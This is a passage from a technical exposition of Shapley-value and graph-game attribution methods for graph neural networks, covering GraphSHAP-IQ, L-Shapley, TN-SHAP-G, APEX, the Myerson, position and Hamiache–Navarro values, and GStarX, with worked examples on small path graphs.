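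When the prediction concerns the whole graph, these zeros do not make any node a null player. Each node belongs to its own receptive field, so the architecture never forces its attribution to be 0. But if a model classifies a single account in a social network, every account outside that account's receptive field is a null player and gets 0.

The readout assumption is essential. Suppose a one-layer network adds each node's number to its neighbours' numbers, and the readout squares the sum of the results. On the four-node path the output is $(2x_1 + 3x_2 + 3x_3 + 2x_4)^2$, which contains the term $8x_1x_4$. Nodes 1 and 4 now have a joint dividend of 8, although no node receives messages from both. Muschalik and colleagues found the same effect when they trained a pair of two-layer GNNs on Mutagenicity, a collection of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations. One network had a linear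 readout, and the other had a small neural network in its place. Their accuracy was comparable, but the second network had dividends that crossed the boundaries of the receptive fields. The two networks' simpler explanations still looked similar and pointed to the same nitrogen dioxide groups.

The result can also fail because of how nodes are removed. If the analyst deletes nodes and the readout averages over those that remain, the divisor is the number of nodes left in the whole graph, so distant nodes can share a dividend.

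### GraphSHAP-IQ

Muschalik and colleagues turned the theorem into an algorithm called GraphSHAP-IQ. It lists every set of nodes that fits inside some receptive field, runs the network once for each set, computes the sets' dividends and splits each dividend equally among the set's members. It needs no other runs, because every subset of a listed set is also on the list. The attributions are the exact Shapley values of the network's game, so efficiency holds exactly for the network's score. For a classifier, this score is the logit, the raw score of a class before the network converts scores into probabilities. The conversion is not linear, so the theorem does not cover the probabilities.

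On the four-node path with one layer, the list has 12 coalitions instead of 16, a small reduction. On a path of 30 nodes, it has 116 coalitions with one layer and 1,600 with three, while the full game has about 1.07 billion. In general, if the largest receptive field has $k$ nodes, the algorithm needs at most $n \cdot 2^k$ runs. The number of runs grows linearly with the number of nodes but exponentially with the size of the receptive fields, so dense graphs and deep networks remain difficult.

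Real molecules are sparse enough to benefit from GraphSHAP-IQ. For one 30-atom molecule, it needed 7,693 runs of the network. Across eight chemical data sets, Muschalik and colleagues report speed-ups of $10^4$ to $10^9$ for one-layer networks and $10^2$ to $10^6$ for three-layer networks. With one- or two-layer networks, many graphs with more than 100 nodes needed fewer than 100,000 runs. Some of the larger run counts are upper bounds, because the researchers did not count the sets exactly when a receptive field had more than 23 nodes.

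When the exact calculation requires too much computation, the user can limit the size of the sets whose dividends the algorithm computes. The algorithm then assigns the rest of each larger receptive field's value to that field as a whole, and adjusts one of the largest fields so that the total is correct. This approximation therefore satisfies efficiency but may not preserve the graph's symmetry.

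In the four-node game, for example, an algorithm with a limit of 1 computes dividends only for single nodes, and these are all 0. It then assigns 2 to each of {1,2}, {3,4}, {1,2,3} and {2,3,4}. The sum is 8 because the algorithm counts the edge between nodes 2 and 3 in both of the larger fields. To bring the total back to 6, it has to take 2 from one of them. If it chooses {1,2,3}, the attributions are (1, 1.67, 1.67, 1.67) instead of (1, 2, 2, 1), so nodes 1 and 4 no longer receive equal attributions.

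Muschalik and colleagues tested the approximation on graphs of 20 to 40 nodes from three data sets, giving every method the same number of runs. GraphSHAP-IQ had a lower mean squared error than the sampling methods when most interactions involved few nodes, as expected, since the approximation computes the dividends of small sets of nodes exactly and estimates those of large ones.

### L-Shapley

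An older shortcut ignores everything far from the node whose credit it calculates. L-Shapley, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2019, computes node $i$'s Shapley value in a smaller game that contains only the nodes at most $\lambda$ edges from $i$. In terms of dividends, node $i$ gets

$$\sum_{T \ni i,\; T \subseteq N_i^{(\lambda)}} \frac{m(T)}{|T|},$$

so it collects its share of a dividend only if all the other members are within $\lambda$ edges of it. The calculation uses a different small game for each node, and in general the results do not add up to the value of any one game. On the path 1–2–3 with $\lambda = 1$, L-Shapley falls short of the total of 6 in all three of the running examples.

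| Game | Shapley values | L-Shapley, $\lambda = 1$ | L-Shapley total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | (2, 2, 2) | (0, 2, 0) | 2 |
| Ends | (3, 0, 3) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Pairs | (2, 2, 2) | (1, 2, 1) | 4 |

In the ends game, nodes 1 and 3 are two edges apart, so neither node's small game contains the other, and none of the prediction is assigned to any node.

Muschalik and colleagues prove that, when $\lambda = \ell$, L-Shapley gives a node its exact attribution in the game for that node's own representation. The result does not extend to the other nodes in that game. For example, if the product game describes node 2's representation after one layer, L-Shapley correctly gives node 2 an attribution of 2 but wrongly gives its neighbours 0. L-Shapley also performed poorly in their experiments on whole-graph predictions.

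Their claim that for such predictions it becomes exact only once every neighbourhood includes the whole graph is too strong, however. Their theorem implies that a smaller radius is enough when the readout is linear. Two nodes that share a dividend both lie within $\ell$ edges of some third node, so they are at most $2\ell$ edges apart, and $\lambda = 2\ell$ is always enough. Efficiency then holds for the network's score. But this radius can require far more computation than GraphSHAP-IQ. For a three-layer network on a 30-node path, most nodes would each need a game of 13 players with 8,192 coalitions, while GraphSHAP-IQ covers the entire path with 1,600.

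### TN-SHAP-G

Both exactness results require a linear readout. *TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026) avoids this condition by fitting a surrogate, a simpler function, to a sample of coalition values. The method needs only the network's outputs, so it works for any architecture.

The surrogate is a tensor network, which replaces a table of $2^n$ entries, one for each coalition, with a small table for each node. The entries in a node's table depend on whether the node is present and on which of $\chi$ possible states each of its edges is in. To compute a coalition's value, one multiplies the matching entries from all the nodes for each combination of edge states, then sums the products.

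The number $\chi$ limits how much one side of the graph can depend on the other. In the four-node game, nodes 1 and 2 affect the other half in three independent ways, depending on whether node 2 is absent, present alone or present with node 1. The middle edge therefore needs at least three states to reproduce the game exactly. If $\chi$ is too small, some error remains however much training data is used.

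After the fit, the surrogate's Shapley values are easy to compute. Node $i$'s Shapley value is the average of its weighted Banzhaf values $g_i(t)$ over all probabilities $t$ between 0 and 1. Since $g_i$ is a polynomial of degree at most $n-1$, its values at $n$ points determine it. For node 2 in the four-node game, $g_2(t) = 4t$, so its Shapley value is 2.

Efficiency holds exactly for the surrogate, whose attributions sum to its value for the full coalition minus its value for the empty one. It holds only approximately for the network. If the surrogate's error is at most $\varepsilon$ on every coalition, the total is off by at most $2\varepsilon$, and Heidari and Rabusseau prove the same bound for each attribution. But training does not guarantee a small $\varepsilon$, because it minimises the average squared error on sampled coalitions, and the error on a few unsampled ones could be much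 larger. Mirror-image nodes may also get slightly different attributions, since each node has its own table and the fit does not force the tables to match.

In tests on Mutagenicity graphs with at most 20 nodes, the attributions had an average cosine similarity of 0.993 to the exact Shapley values. The method needed about 50 runs of the network to exceed 0.95, compared with 500 for sampling orders of arrival. But cosine similarity is a weak test of efficiency because it ignores scale. For example, (1, 2, 2, 1) and (2, 4, 4, 2) have a similarity of 1, although their totals are 6 and 12.

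Training the surrogate is slow. On 20 Mutagenicity graphs, Heidari and Rabusseau measured 197.8 seconds for TN-SHAP-G and 11.6 seconds for GraphSHAP-IQ with one explanation requested per graph. With 50 requests per graph, TN-SHAP-G was faster, at 301 seconds to 579. But the GraphSHAP-IQ time includes starting again for each request, which a user could avoid by saving its dividends and reusing them. The better reason to choose TN-SHAP-G is that the network has a nonlinear readout or its internals are not available.

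### APEX

A different approach is to design the network so that its attributions are easy to compute. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) do this for the Aumann–Shapley value with their APEX framework, presented in *A Polynomial Architecture–Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann–Shapley Attribution in GNNs*. The Aumann–Shapley value is the continuous counterpart of the Shapley value, and Integrated Gradients computes it along a straight line from the baseline to the input.

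The Aumann–Shapley value is efficient in theory, but for most networks software has to approximate the integral from gradients at a limited number of points. For the earlier model $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at the input (5, 1), a single gradient at the midpoint of the line gives attributions of 135 and 27, which sum to 162 instead of 216. Two gradients, taken about 21 and 79 per cent of the way along the line, give the exact attributions of 180 and 36. These positions come from Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which uses $m$ points to integrate any polynomial of degree up to $2m-1$ exactly.

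An ordinary GNN is not a polynomial, so Feng and colleagues built one that is. Their network, PolyGIN, modifies the Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN), a standard GNN in which each node sums its neighbours' representations. It replaces the usual nonlinear step with

$$\sigma(z) = z + \theta z^2,$$

where $\theta$ is learned, and it replaces the usual normalisation, which divides by statistics of the data, with multiplication by learned constants. Only the squaring raises the degree, and it at most doubles it. After $L$ such blocks the output has degree at most $2^L$ and its gradient has degree at most $2^L - 1$, so $2^{L-1}$ points give the exact integral. Feng and colleagues used four blocks and needed eight points, at which the gap between the attributions and the change in output fell to the level of rounding error.

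Efficiency thus holds for PolyGIN's logit, up to rounding, and still holds after summing each node's feature attributions. These sums are generally not the Shapley values of the game that switches whole nodes on and off. PolyGIN's squaring step produces many terms like $x_1^2x_2$. With both inputs equal to 1 and a baseline of 0, the Shapley values for this term are 1/2 each, while the Aumann–Shapley values are 2/3 and 1/3.

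The restriction had little effect on accuracy in the tests. PolyGIN's average over ten training runs was less than one percentage point below GIN's on four data sets and 0.7 points above it on the fifth, BACE, a set of molecules. Training took longer on three of the five data sets. On Mutagenicity, for example, PolyGIN used 800 passes through the data and GIN used 100. Depth is a greater constraint. Ten blocks would allow a degree of 1,024 and require 512 points, and repeated squaring can make the numbers inside the network very large. A user who already has a trained GNN would also have to replace it.

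Feng and colleagues also tested how far the predicted probability fell when they scrambled the features of the highest-ranked nodes, and how well it held up when only those nodes kept their features. APEX did better than the other explanation methods on both tests, but ordinary Integrated Gradients gave nearly identical results when applied to the same PolyGIN models. The exact integral removes a numerical error and requires fewer gradient evaluations, but it barely changed how well the selected nodes accounted for the prediction.

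## Values that count only connected sets of nodes

The Shapley value gives node 2 no credit in the ends game for linking nodes 1 and 3. Other rules from game theory use the edges as well as the coalition values. The best known is the Myerson value, which Roger Myerson introduced in *Graphs and Cooperation in Games* (1977). He assumed that players can cooperate only if they can communicate, directly or through other members of their coalition.

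### The graph-restricted game

Take a coalition $S$ and keep only the edges between its members. The coalition then consists of one or more connected parts, called components. In the graph-restricted game, the coalition is worth the sum of what its components are worth separately:

$$v^G(S) = \sum_{C \in S/G} v(C),$$

where $S/G$ is the set of components of $S$ in the graph $G$. A connected coalition keeps its original value. The Myerson value is the Shapley value of this new game.

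On the path 1–2–3, the only disconnected coalition is {1,3}, so the restriction changes only $v(\{1,3\})$, which becomes $v(\{1\}) + v(\{3\})$. This sum is 0 in all three running examples.

| Game | Value of {1,3} before and after | Non-zero dividends after | Shapley value | Myerson value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0, 0 | 6 for {1,2,3} | (2, 2, 2) | (2, 2, 2) |
| Ends | 6, 0 | 6 for {1,2,3} | (3, 0, 3) | (2, 2, 2) |
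| Pairs | 2, 0 | 2 for {1,2}, {2,3} and {1,2,3} | (2, 2, 2) | (5/3, 8/3, 5/3) |

In the ends game, node 2 is a null player but gets 2 for connecting the other two nodes. In the pairs game, the three players are interchangeable, yet node 2 gets more than its neighbours. The Myerson value therefore violates both the null player axiom and symmetry if we apply them to the original game. It also violates strong monotonicity. Node 2 contributes nothing to any coalition in either the ends game or a game where every coalition is worth 0, but it gets 2 in the first and 0 in the second.

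All these axioms still hold for the restricted game. Bui, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) write in *Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index* that the Myerson value retains all the characteristics of the Shapley value, but this is true only for the restricted game. Linearity also holds for the original game, since each value of $v^G$ is a sum of values of $v$. So does anonymity, provided the relabelling applies to the graph as well as to the players.

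Dividends make the Myerson value easy to compute on a tree, which is a connected graph without cycles. After the restriction, the unanimity game $u_T$ equals 1 only when the coalition contains $T$ and the nodes that connect the members of $T$. Each dividend $m(T)$ is therefore split equally among the nodes in the smallest connected set that contains $T$. In the pairs game, each pair has a dividend of 2. Nodes 1 and 2 share the dividend of {1,2}, nodes 2 and 3 share that of {2,3}, and all three nodes share that of {1,3} because node 2 connects the other two. Node 2 gets 1 + 1 + 2/3 = 8/3.

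A connecting node gets a smaller attribution if another path connects the same nodes. Suppose we add a node 4 with edges to nodes 1 and 3, so that the path becomes a ring, and the game's value is still 6 when nodes 1 and 3 are present. Node 2 now makes a difference only if it arrives after nodes 1 and 3 and before node 4, which happens in 2 of the 24 orders. Its attribution falls from 2 to 0.5, and the Myerson values for nodes 1 to 4 are (2.5, 0.5, 2.5, 0.5).

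Subtracting the Shapley value from the Myerson value shows how much of a node's attribution comes from its position. In the ends game the differences are (−1, 2, −1). *Game-theoretic Network Centrality* (Tarkowski, Michalak and colleagues, 2018) describes this difference as a measure of a node's importance in a network and credits the measure to Gómez and colleagues (2003). An explanation that reports the two numbers separately lets the reader tell a node whose own features matter from one that only relays.

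### Component efficiency and fairness

Myerson showed that two axioms determine his value. A rule now takes a game and a graph, and returns attributions $\phi_i(v, G)$. Component efficiency requires that, for every component $C$ of the whole graph,

$$\sum_{i \in C} \phi_i(v, G) = v(C).$$

If the graph is connected, this is ordinary efficiency. Fairness concerns the removal of an edge between two nodes $i$ and $j$. If $G - ij$ is the graph without that edge, then

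$$\phi_i(v, G) - \phi_i(v, G - ij) = \phi_j(v, G) - \phi_j(v, G - ij).$$

Removing an edge must change the attributions of the two nodes it connects by the same amount. In the pairs game, removing the edge between nodes 1 and 2 leaves node 1 alone with an attribution of 0, while nodes 2 and 3 split their joint value of 2 equally. Node 1 drops from 5/3 to 0 and node 2 from 8/3 to 1, so each loses 5/3.

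The proof that no other rule satisfies both axioms is an induction on the number of edges.

1. Without edges, every node is its own component, and component efficiency gives it $v(\{i\})$.
2. Suppose that the axioms determine the attributions for every graph with fewer edges than $G$. For each edge of $G$, fairness then fixes the difference between the attributions of its two ends, because both attributions in $G - ij$ are already known.
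3. Within a component, a chain of edges leads from any node to any other, so all the differences are fixed. Component efficiency fixes the sum, and together they determine every attribution. ∎

For the ends game on the path, removing either edge leaves every component worth 0, so every attribution is 0. Nodes 1 and 2 must therefore have equal attributions in the full path, as must nodes 2 and 3. The attributions total 6, so each is 2. *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (Tang and Ogaku, 2025) generalizes this result to any tree. If a game has a nonzero value only when the whole path between two nodes is present, the two axioms require an equal split among the nodes on that path.

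The Myerson value satisfies the axioms. Component efficiency holds because the restricted game is a sum of separate games, one for each component, and every player outside a component is a null player in that component's game. Fairness holds because the restricted games for $G$ and $G - ij$ differ only on coalitions that contain both $i$ and $j$, so these two players are interchangeable in the difference between the games. By symmetry and linearity, removing the link $ij$ changes both players' values by the same amount.

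Fairness is the edge version of balanced contributions, which compares the effects of removing players. It requires adding or removing an edge to change the attributions of its two ends by the same amount, though the attributions themselves can differ. Tarkowski and colleagues' review adds a property called stability. If two disjoint coalitions are never worth less together than apart, adding an edge never lowers the Myerson value of either end. Neural networks often assign coalitions values that don't meet this condition, in which case a new edge can lower the attributions of both nodes.

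### When the parts do not add up

For some networks, the restriction doesn't change the attributions. This happens if a GNN sums its node representations and applies a linear output layer with no constant term, and the analyst deletes absent nodes. No messages pass between disconnected parts, so the output for a disconnected coalition is the sum of the outputs for its components. The graph-restricted game is therefore the same as the original game, and the Myerson value equals the Shapley value. The two-layer network that gave (3.17, 3.67, 3.17) under deletion is an example, because {1,3} was worth 2 and nodes 1 and 3 were worth 1 each.

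In the GNN version of the ends game, {1,3} has a value of 6 when node 2 is blanked, because node 2 still relays messages. If the analyst deleted node 2 instead, {1,3} would have a value of 0 and the ordinary Shapley value would be (2, 2, 2). Deleting nodes rather than blanking them can therefore credit node 2 for its position without a new attribution rule.

The assumption that the outputs for disconnected parts add up fails for a network that averages its node representations. Suppose a graph consists of two parts of equal size with no edge between them, and such a network returns 0.9 for one part and 0.1 for the other. The network returns 0.5 for the whole graph, but component efficiency requires the attributions to sum to 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0, which is twice the prediction.

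If each part is a single node, adding an edge that doesn't affect the network's output connects the graph, and the total attribution drops to the correct 0.5. Fairness requires both attributions to fall by the same amount, 0.25, so they go from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.65, −0.15). The ordinary Shapley value is (0.65, −0.15) with or without the edge.

The problem also affects connected graphs, where the total is right but the shares can be wrong. Suppose a network returns the average score of the nodes present, and the nodes of the path 1–2–3 score 6, 0 and 6. The prediction for the whole path is 4. When node 2 joins {1,3}, the average falls from 6 to 4. In the restricted game, the value falls from 12 to 4, because nodes 1 and 3 are not connected without node 2 and their separate averages are added. This addition alone lowers node 2's attribution from −1.67 under the Shapley value to −3.67 under the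 Myerson value.

A constant in the output causes a similar distortion, because the restricted game counts it once for every component. Suppose a model returns the same number $c$ for every non-empty graph, and the empty coalition is worth 0. On the path, {1,3} is then worth $2c$ in the restricted game, and the Myerson values are ($c/2$, 0, $c/2$), whereas the Shapley value gives each node $c/3$. On any tree, the number of components in a coalition is its number of nodes minus its number of edges. Each node therefore adds $c$, and each edge subtracts $c$, split equally between its two ends, so a node with $d$ edges gets $c(1 - d/2)$. A hub with four leaves gets $-c$, while each leaf gets $c/2$.

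If the whole graph has two components, even the total is wrong, because it includes the constant twice. An analyst can avoid this by subtracting the constant from the output before forming the game. Subtracting the average prediction over a data set instead usually doesn't work, because that average differs from the constant.

*Monte Carlo Techniques for Approximating the Myerson Value* (Tarkowski, Matejczyk and colleagues, 2020) mentions setting the value of a disconnected coalition to 0 instead. This would avoid double counting but create interactions that aren't in the model. If each node of the path adds 1 to the output, {1,3} would be worth 0 instead of 2, and the attributions would be (2/3, 5/3, 2/3). Summing the values of the components gives the correct attributions, (1, 1, 1).

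Bui and colleagues defend the restriction on other grounds. It avoids running the network on disconnected graphs, which may be unlike its training data. This is a good reason to avoid those runs, but it doesn't show that the sum is a good substitute for the missing output. An analyst can check the substitution on a sample of disconnected coalitions from graphs the network should be able to handle. The substitution is likely to fail if the network averages its nodes.

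### Computing the Myerson value

Another advantage is that only connected coalitions need runs of the network. The review by Tarkowski and colleagues gives a formula for the Myerson value in terms of these coalitions. For a connected set $S$, let $N(S)$ be the set of nodes outside $S$ that have an edge to it, and write $s = |S|$ and $k = |N(S)|$. Then

$$\phi_i(v,G) = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{(s-1)!\,k!}{(s+k)!}\, v(S) \;-\; \sum_{S:\, i \in N(S)} \frac{s!\,(k-1)!}{(s+k)!}\, v(S),$$

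where both sums include only connected sets.

The weights are probabilities when the nodes arrive in random order. The weight in the first sum is the probability that $i$ completes $S$ before any neighbour of $S$ arrives, which makes $S$ a component. The weight in the second sum is the probability that $S$ is already complete when $i$, the first of its neighbours, arrives, so that $S$ stops being a separate component. For node 1 in the pairs game, the first sum is 2/6 + 6/3 = 7/3 and the second is 2/3, so the difference is 5/3, as before.

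How much this reduces the number of sets depends on the graph. A path of 30 nodes has 465 connected sets, compared with about 1.07 billion coalitions. A star with one hub and 29 leaves has about 537 million, since the hub forms a connected set with any selection of leaves. An algorithm that Skibski and colleagues published in 2014 takes time proportional to the number of connected sets multiplied by the number of edges, so it is fast on chains and slow on graphs with large hubs.

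Sampling orders of arrival is possible too, but hubs make the estimates noisier. The Monte Carlo paper by Tarkowski and colleagues gives the example of a star with four leaves, where a coalition is worth the square of its size. In the ordinary game, each player adds between 1 and 9. In the restricted game, the hub adds 25 − 4 = 21 when it joins the four separate leaves. The number of samples required by their error bound grows with the square of the range of contributions. Here that range increases from 8 to 20, so the hub needs about six times as many samples. Tarkowski and colleagues got the best results with a hybrid method that computes the contributions to very small and very large coalitions exactly and samples the rest.

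Heidari and Rabusseau's tensor-network surrogate can also supply the coalition values, without retraining for the new game. They could check its Myerson values against exact ones for only three molecular graphs, each with fewer than 15 nodes. The average cosine similarity was 0.965, and the lowest was 0.912. For the largest graph, the calculation took 0.76 seconds with the surrogate and 168.9 seconds with the exact method. Three graphs are too few to show how accuracy changes with graph size.

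### C-Shapley for text and other sequences

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) were the first to use these ideas to explain models. Their paper, *L-Shapley and C-Shapley*, treats the words of a sentence as nodes on a path. L-Shapley considers all coalitions of nearby words, while C-Shapley considers only the connected ones, or runs of consecutive words. In one example, a review contains "It is not heartwarming", and the full calculation for "not" includes the coalition "It not heartwarming". C-Shapley leaves this out and uses "not heartwarming" instead.

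For word $i$ and a neighbourhood of radius $r$, the published formula is

$$\sum_{U} \frac{2}{(|U|+2)(|U|+1)|U|}\left( v(U) - v(U \setminus \{i\}) \right),$$

where $U$ ranges over the connected sets that contain $i$ and lie within $r$ steps of it. The number of model runs grows in proportion to the length of the sentence and the square of the radius. Chen and colleagues derive the weights from the Myerson value, under the assumption that the effects of disconnected sets of words add up.

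Zhang and colleagues found an error in this formula, which we can check with the probabilities above. When $i$ arrives, it joins some components into a new component $U$. The probability of a given $U$ is $(u-1)!\,k!/(u+k)!$, where $u$ is its size and $k$ is its number of outside neighbours. The published weight is this probability with $k = 2$, so it is wrong for a run at the start or end of a sentence, which has only one outside neighbour, and for the whole sentence, which has none.

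For node 1 on the three-node path, the correct weights for {1}, {1,2} and {1,2,3} are 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3, which sum to 1. The published formula gives 1/3, 1/12 and 1/30, which sum to 0.45. Even with the correct weights, the formula equals the Myerson value only if $v(U \setminus \{i\})$ is computed in the restricted game, because removing a word from the middle of a run leaves two separate parts. The table shows the effect of both problems when the radius is large enough to include the whole path.

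| Game | C-Shapley as published | Correct weights, original game | Correct weights, restricted game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | (2, 2, 2) | (2, 2, 2) |
| Ends | (0.2, 0, 0.2) | (2, 0, 2) | (2, 2, 2) |
| Pairs | (0.3, 0.47, 0.3) | (1.67, 2, 1.67) | (1.67, 2.67, 1.67) |

The correction Zhang and colleagues published works for sequences but not for all graphs. It uses $k$ where the formula needs $k!$, and it counts the edges leaving $U$ instead of $U$'s neighbouring nodes. For a hub with three leaves, the set containing only the hub should have weight 1/4, since the hub arrives first in a quarter of the orders, but their formula gives 1/8.

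A small radius causes a separate loss. For a word in the middle of a long sentence, the published weights are correct for all runs that don't reach the ends, but with a radius of 2 they sum to only 0.64. If every word adds a fixed amount to the output, each middle word is credited with 64 per cent of its amount. This may not change how the middle words rank, but it violates efficiency.

### The position value

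The Myerson value gives every node on a connecting path the same share of a joint effect, whether it has one edge on that path or two. The position value gives more to nodes with more of the relevant edges. It goes back to Meessen's 1988 master's thesis and a 1992 paper by Borm, Owen and Tijs. The edges become the players, and a set of edges is worth the sum of the values of the components it creates. Each edge's Shapley value in this game is split equally between the two nodes it joins. This assumes that single nodes are worth 0, as in the three running examples. Otherwise, each node first receives the value it has on its own.

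In the ends game on the path, the two edges are worth 6 together and nothing separately, so each gets 3. Each edge's credit is split equally between its two nodes, which gives attributions of (1.5, 3, 1.5). In the pairs game, the first edge to arrive adds 2 and the second adds 4, so each edge again averages 3 over the two orders and the attributions are the same.

The position value satisfies component efficiency but not fairness. Removing an edge in the ends game reduces all attributions to 0, so the end node on that edge loses 1.5 and node 2 loses 3. Slikker showed in 2005 that a condition called balanced link contributions can replace fairness. For any two nodes $i$ and $j$, the total that $i$ loses from removing each of $j$'s edges separately must equal the total that $j$ loses from removing each of $i$'s edges separately. In the ends game, node 1 loses 1.5 for each of node 2's two edges,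 and node 2 loses 3 for node 1's only edge, so both totals are 3. *Characterizations of the position value for hypergraph communication situations* (2016) studies the position value for hypergraphs, in which one link can join more than two players.

The edge credits can be useful to a chemist who wants to know which bonds matter. Splitting each edge's credit equally between its two nodes is harder to justify, because node 2 then gets half of the output in all three games on the path, whether or not its own features have any effect.

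### The Hamiache–Navarro value

Gérard Hamiache and Florian Navarro published another rule in 2020, now called the HN value. It adapts associated consistency to graphs by letting each coalition claim part of the surplus with its neighbours only. For a connected coalition $S$ with neighbours $N(S)$, the associated game is

$$v^*(S) = v(S) + \tau \sum_{j \in N(S)} \left( v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S) - v(\{j\}) \right),$$

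where $\tau$ is a small positive fraction. A disconnected coalition is worth the sum of the new values of its components. Repeating this operation leads to a limit in which no coalition has a surplus left to claim, and a node's HN value is what it is worth alone in that limit.

The table follows the ends game on the path with $\tau = 1/3$. Nodes 1 and 3 have the same value at every step, as do {1,2} and {2,3}.

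| Step | {1} | {2} | {1,2} | {1,3} | {1,2,3} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 3.33 | 1.33 | 6 |
| 3 | 1.11 | 2.22 | 4 | 2.22 | 6 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.67 | 4.30 | 2.67 | 6 |
| Limit | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 3 | 6 |

At the first step, {1,2} gains a third of the surplus of 6 it would create with node 3. The coalition {1,3} loses its value of 6 because its members aren't neighbours. From the second step on, single nodes can receive part of the value the pairs have gained. Node 2 receives value through two neighbours and each end node through one, so node 2's value is always the sum of the other two nodes' values. The full coalition has no neighbours, so its value stays at 6 and the node values converge to (1.5, 3, 1.5).

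The HN value is the only rule that satisfies both associated consistency for this game and the other two conditions in Hamiache's theorem for the Shapley value. It equals the Shapley value on a complete graph.

On the three-node path, the HN and position values agree whenever single nodes are worth 0, but differ on longer paths. The last column of the next table uses the path 1–2–3–4 and a game worth 6 only if all four nodes are present.

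| Rule | Product game | Ends game | Pairs game | All four nodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | (2, 2, 2) | (3, 0, 3) | (2, 2, 2) | (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5) |
| Myerson value | (2, 2, 2) | (2, 2, 2) | (1.67, 2.67, 1.67) | (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5) |
| Position value | (1.5, 3, 1.5) | (1.5, 3, 1.5) | (1.5, 3, 1.5) | (1, 2, 2, 1) |
| HN value | (1.5, 3, 1.5) | (1.5, 3, 1.5) | (1.5, 3, 1.5) | (0.75, 2.25, 2.25, 0.75) |

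The HN value favours central nodes the most in this last game, even though the output needs every node equally. A user who asks which nodes the prediction depends on would have no reason to prefer these unequal shares. The shares make more sense as a description of each node's role in keeping the graph connected.

### GStarX

Zhang and colleagues brought the HN value to GNNs with GStarX in 2022. They noted that calculating the surplus a single node claims from its neighbours resembles a step of message passing. The resemblance is limited because the fraction $\tau$ is the same for every edge, whereas a trained network can weight its messages differently.

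Their main example is a sentence from a film review, "is still quite good-natured and not a bad way to spend an hour". A parser turns it into a graph in which "not" has an edge to "bad" but none to "good". The Shapley value counts the coalition of "not" and "good", which lowers the credit for "good" even though "not" does not modify "good".

In an invented example, three words form the path good–bad–not. Alone, "good" is worth 2, "bad" −2 and "not" 0. Together, "good" and "bad" are worth 0, "bad" and "not" 2, "good" and "not" −2, and all three words 4. The Shapley value gives each word 1.33. The HN and Myerson values both give 2 to "good", 0 to "bad" and 2 to "not", because "good" and "not" aren't connected, so their joint value of −2 is replaced with the sum of their separate values, 2 + 0. This matches how people read the sentence. But if the network really does respond negatively to "good"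 and "not" together, despite the missing edge, the new attributions don't show that behaviour.

In the test on the real sentence, GStarX gave "good" a normalised score of 0.1152, while GraphSVX, a method based on the Shapley value, gave it 0.0371. The difference is in the predicted direction, but it comes from one word in one sentence, and the two methods differ in more than the value they use.

Zhang and colleagues prefer the HN value to the Myerson value because they consider fairness unrealistic. They argue that losing the edge between a popular hub and a leaf should affect the leaf more, since it becomes isolated. In their example, "quite" is neutral without "good", while "good" is still positive without "quite". But fairness allows the leaf to lose a larger share of its credit. If "good" is worth 4, "quite" 0 and the two together 6, their Myerson values are 5 and 1 with the edge, and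 4 and 0 without it. Each word loses 1, which is all of the credit for "quite" but only a fifth of the credit for "good".

The HN value doesn't do better on this example, because it also splits the surplus equally in a graph with two nodes. With a larger hub, it can do the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues want. In the pairs game on the path, removing the edge between nodes 1 and 2 lowers the leaf's HN value by 1.5, from 1.5 to 0, and the hub's by 2, from 3 to 1. Under the Myerson value, each loses 5/3.

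The experiments compared GStarX with five other methods on six data sets: three of molecules, two of sentences and one of synthetic graphs. Each method selected a subset of nodes or edges as its explanation. The measure, H-Fidelity, combines how far the predicted probability falls when the selected part is removed and how little it falls when only that part is kept, adjusted for the part's size. A score of 0.5 means that neither removing the part nor keeping only that part changed the prediction. Zhang and colleagues tried eight explanation sizes and reported each method's best score.

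GStarX averaged 0.573, and SubgraphX, which uses the Shapley value to search for connected subgraphs, averaged 0.557. GStarX had the highest score on four data sets but scored lower than SubgraphX on the synthetic graphs (0.582 against 0.605) and on BBBP, a set of molecules (0.523 against 0.561). Most of its lead came from MUTAG, another set of molecules, where it scored 0.617 against 0.525. Without MUTAG, which had only 20 test graphs, the averages are 0.564 and 0.563.

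The models in the main comparison did not fit the assumption that the values of disconnected parts add up, because they pooled nodes by average or maximum and the game used the predicted probability minus its average over the data set. For graphs of more than ten nodes, GStarX averaged HN values from random samples of fewer than ten nodes instead of computing the HN value of the whole graph, so component efficiency no longer held. If a prediction depended on twelve nodes being present together, every sample would miss that effect.

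GStarX could also select disconnected nodes, whereas SubgraphX had to return one connected piece. In one MUTAG molecule, GStarX selected only the oxygen atoms of the nitro groups, which chemists associate with mutations. Keeping these atoms alone raised the predicted probability by 0.234, compared with 0.143 for the complete nitro groups. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the oxygen atoms alone are enough for the network's prediction. But this test ran the network on disconnected atoms, the kind of input the HN value is meant to avoid. No experiment replaced the HN value in GStarX with the Shapley value while keeping everything else the same, so the results don't show how much of GStarX's advantage came from the HN value.

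## Sharing a prediction between single nodes and interactions

All the attribution rules so far give each node one number, which combines its effect alone with its joint effect with other nodes. In the ends game, the Shapley values (3, 0, 3) do not show whether nodes 1 and 3 add 3 each or produce 6 only as a pair. The model $3x_1 + 3x_3$ has the same Shapley values, but removing node 1 lowers its output by 3, compared with 6 in the ends game.

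An interaction index also gives numbers to groups of nodes, up to a maximum size $k$ that the analyst chooses. This size is the order of the index. For pairs, the basic quantity is the discrete derivative. For two players $i$ and $j$ and a coalition $T$ that contains neither, it is

$$\delta_{ij}v(T) = v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\}) + v(T).$$

This is how much $i$'s presence changes $j$'s marginal contribution. The two players reinforce each other if it is positive and are partly redundant if it is negative. When $T$ is empty, the discrete derivative is the pair's dividend. For nodes 1 and 3, the derivative is 6 in the ends game, with or without node 2, and always 0 in the model $3x_1 + 3x_3$.

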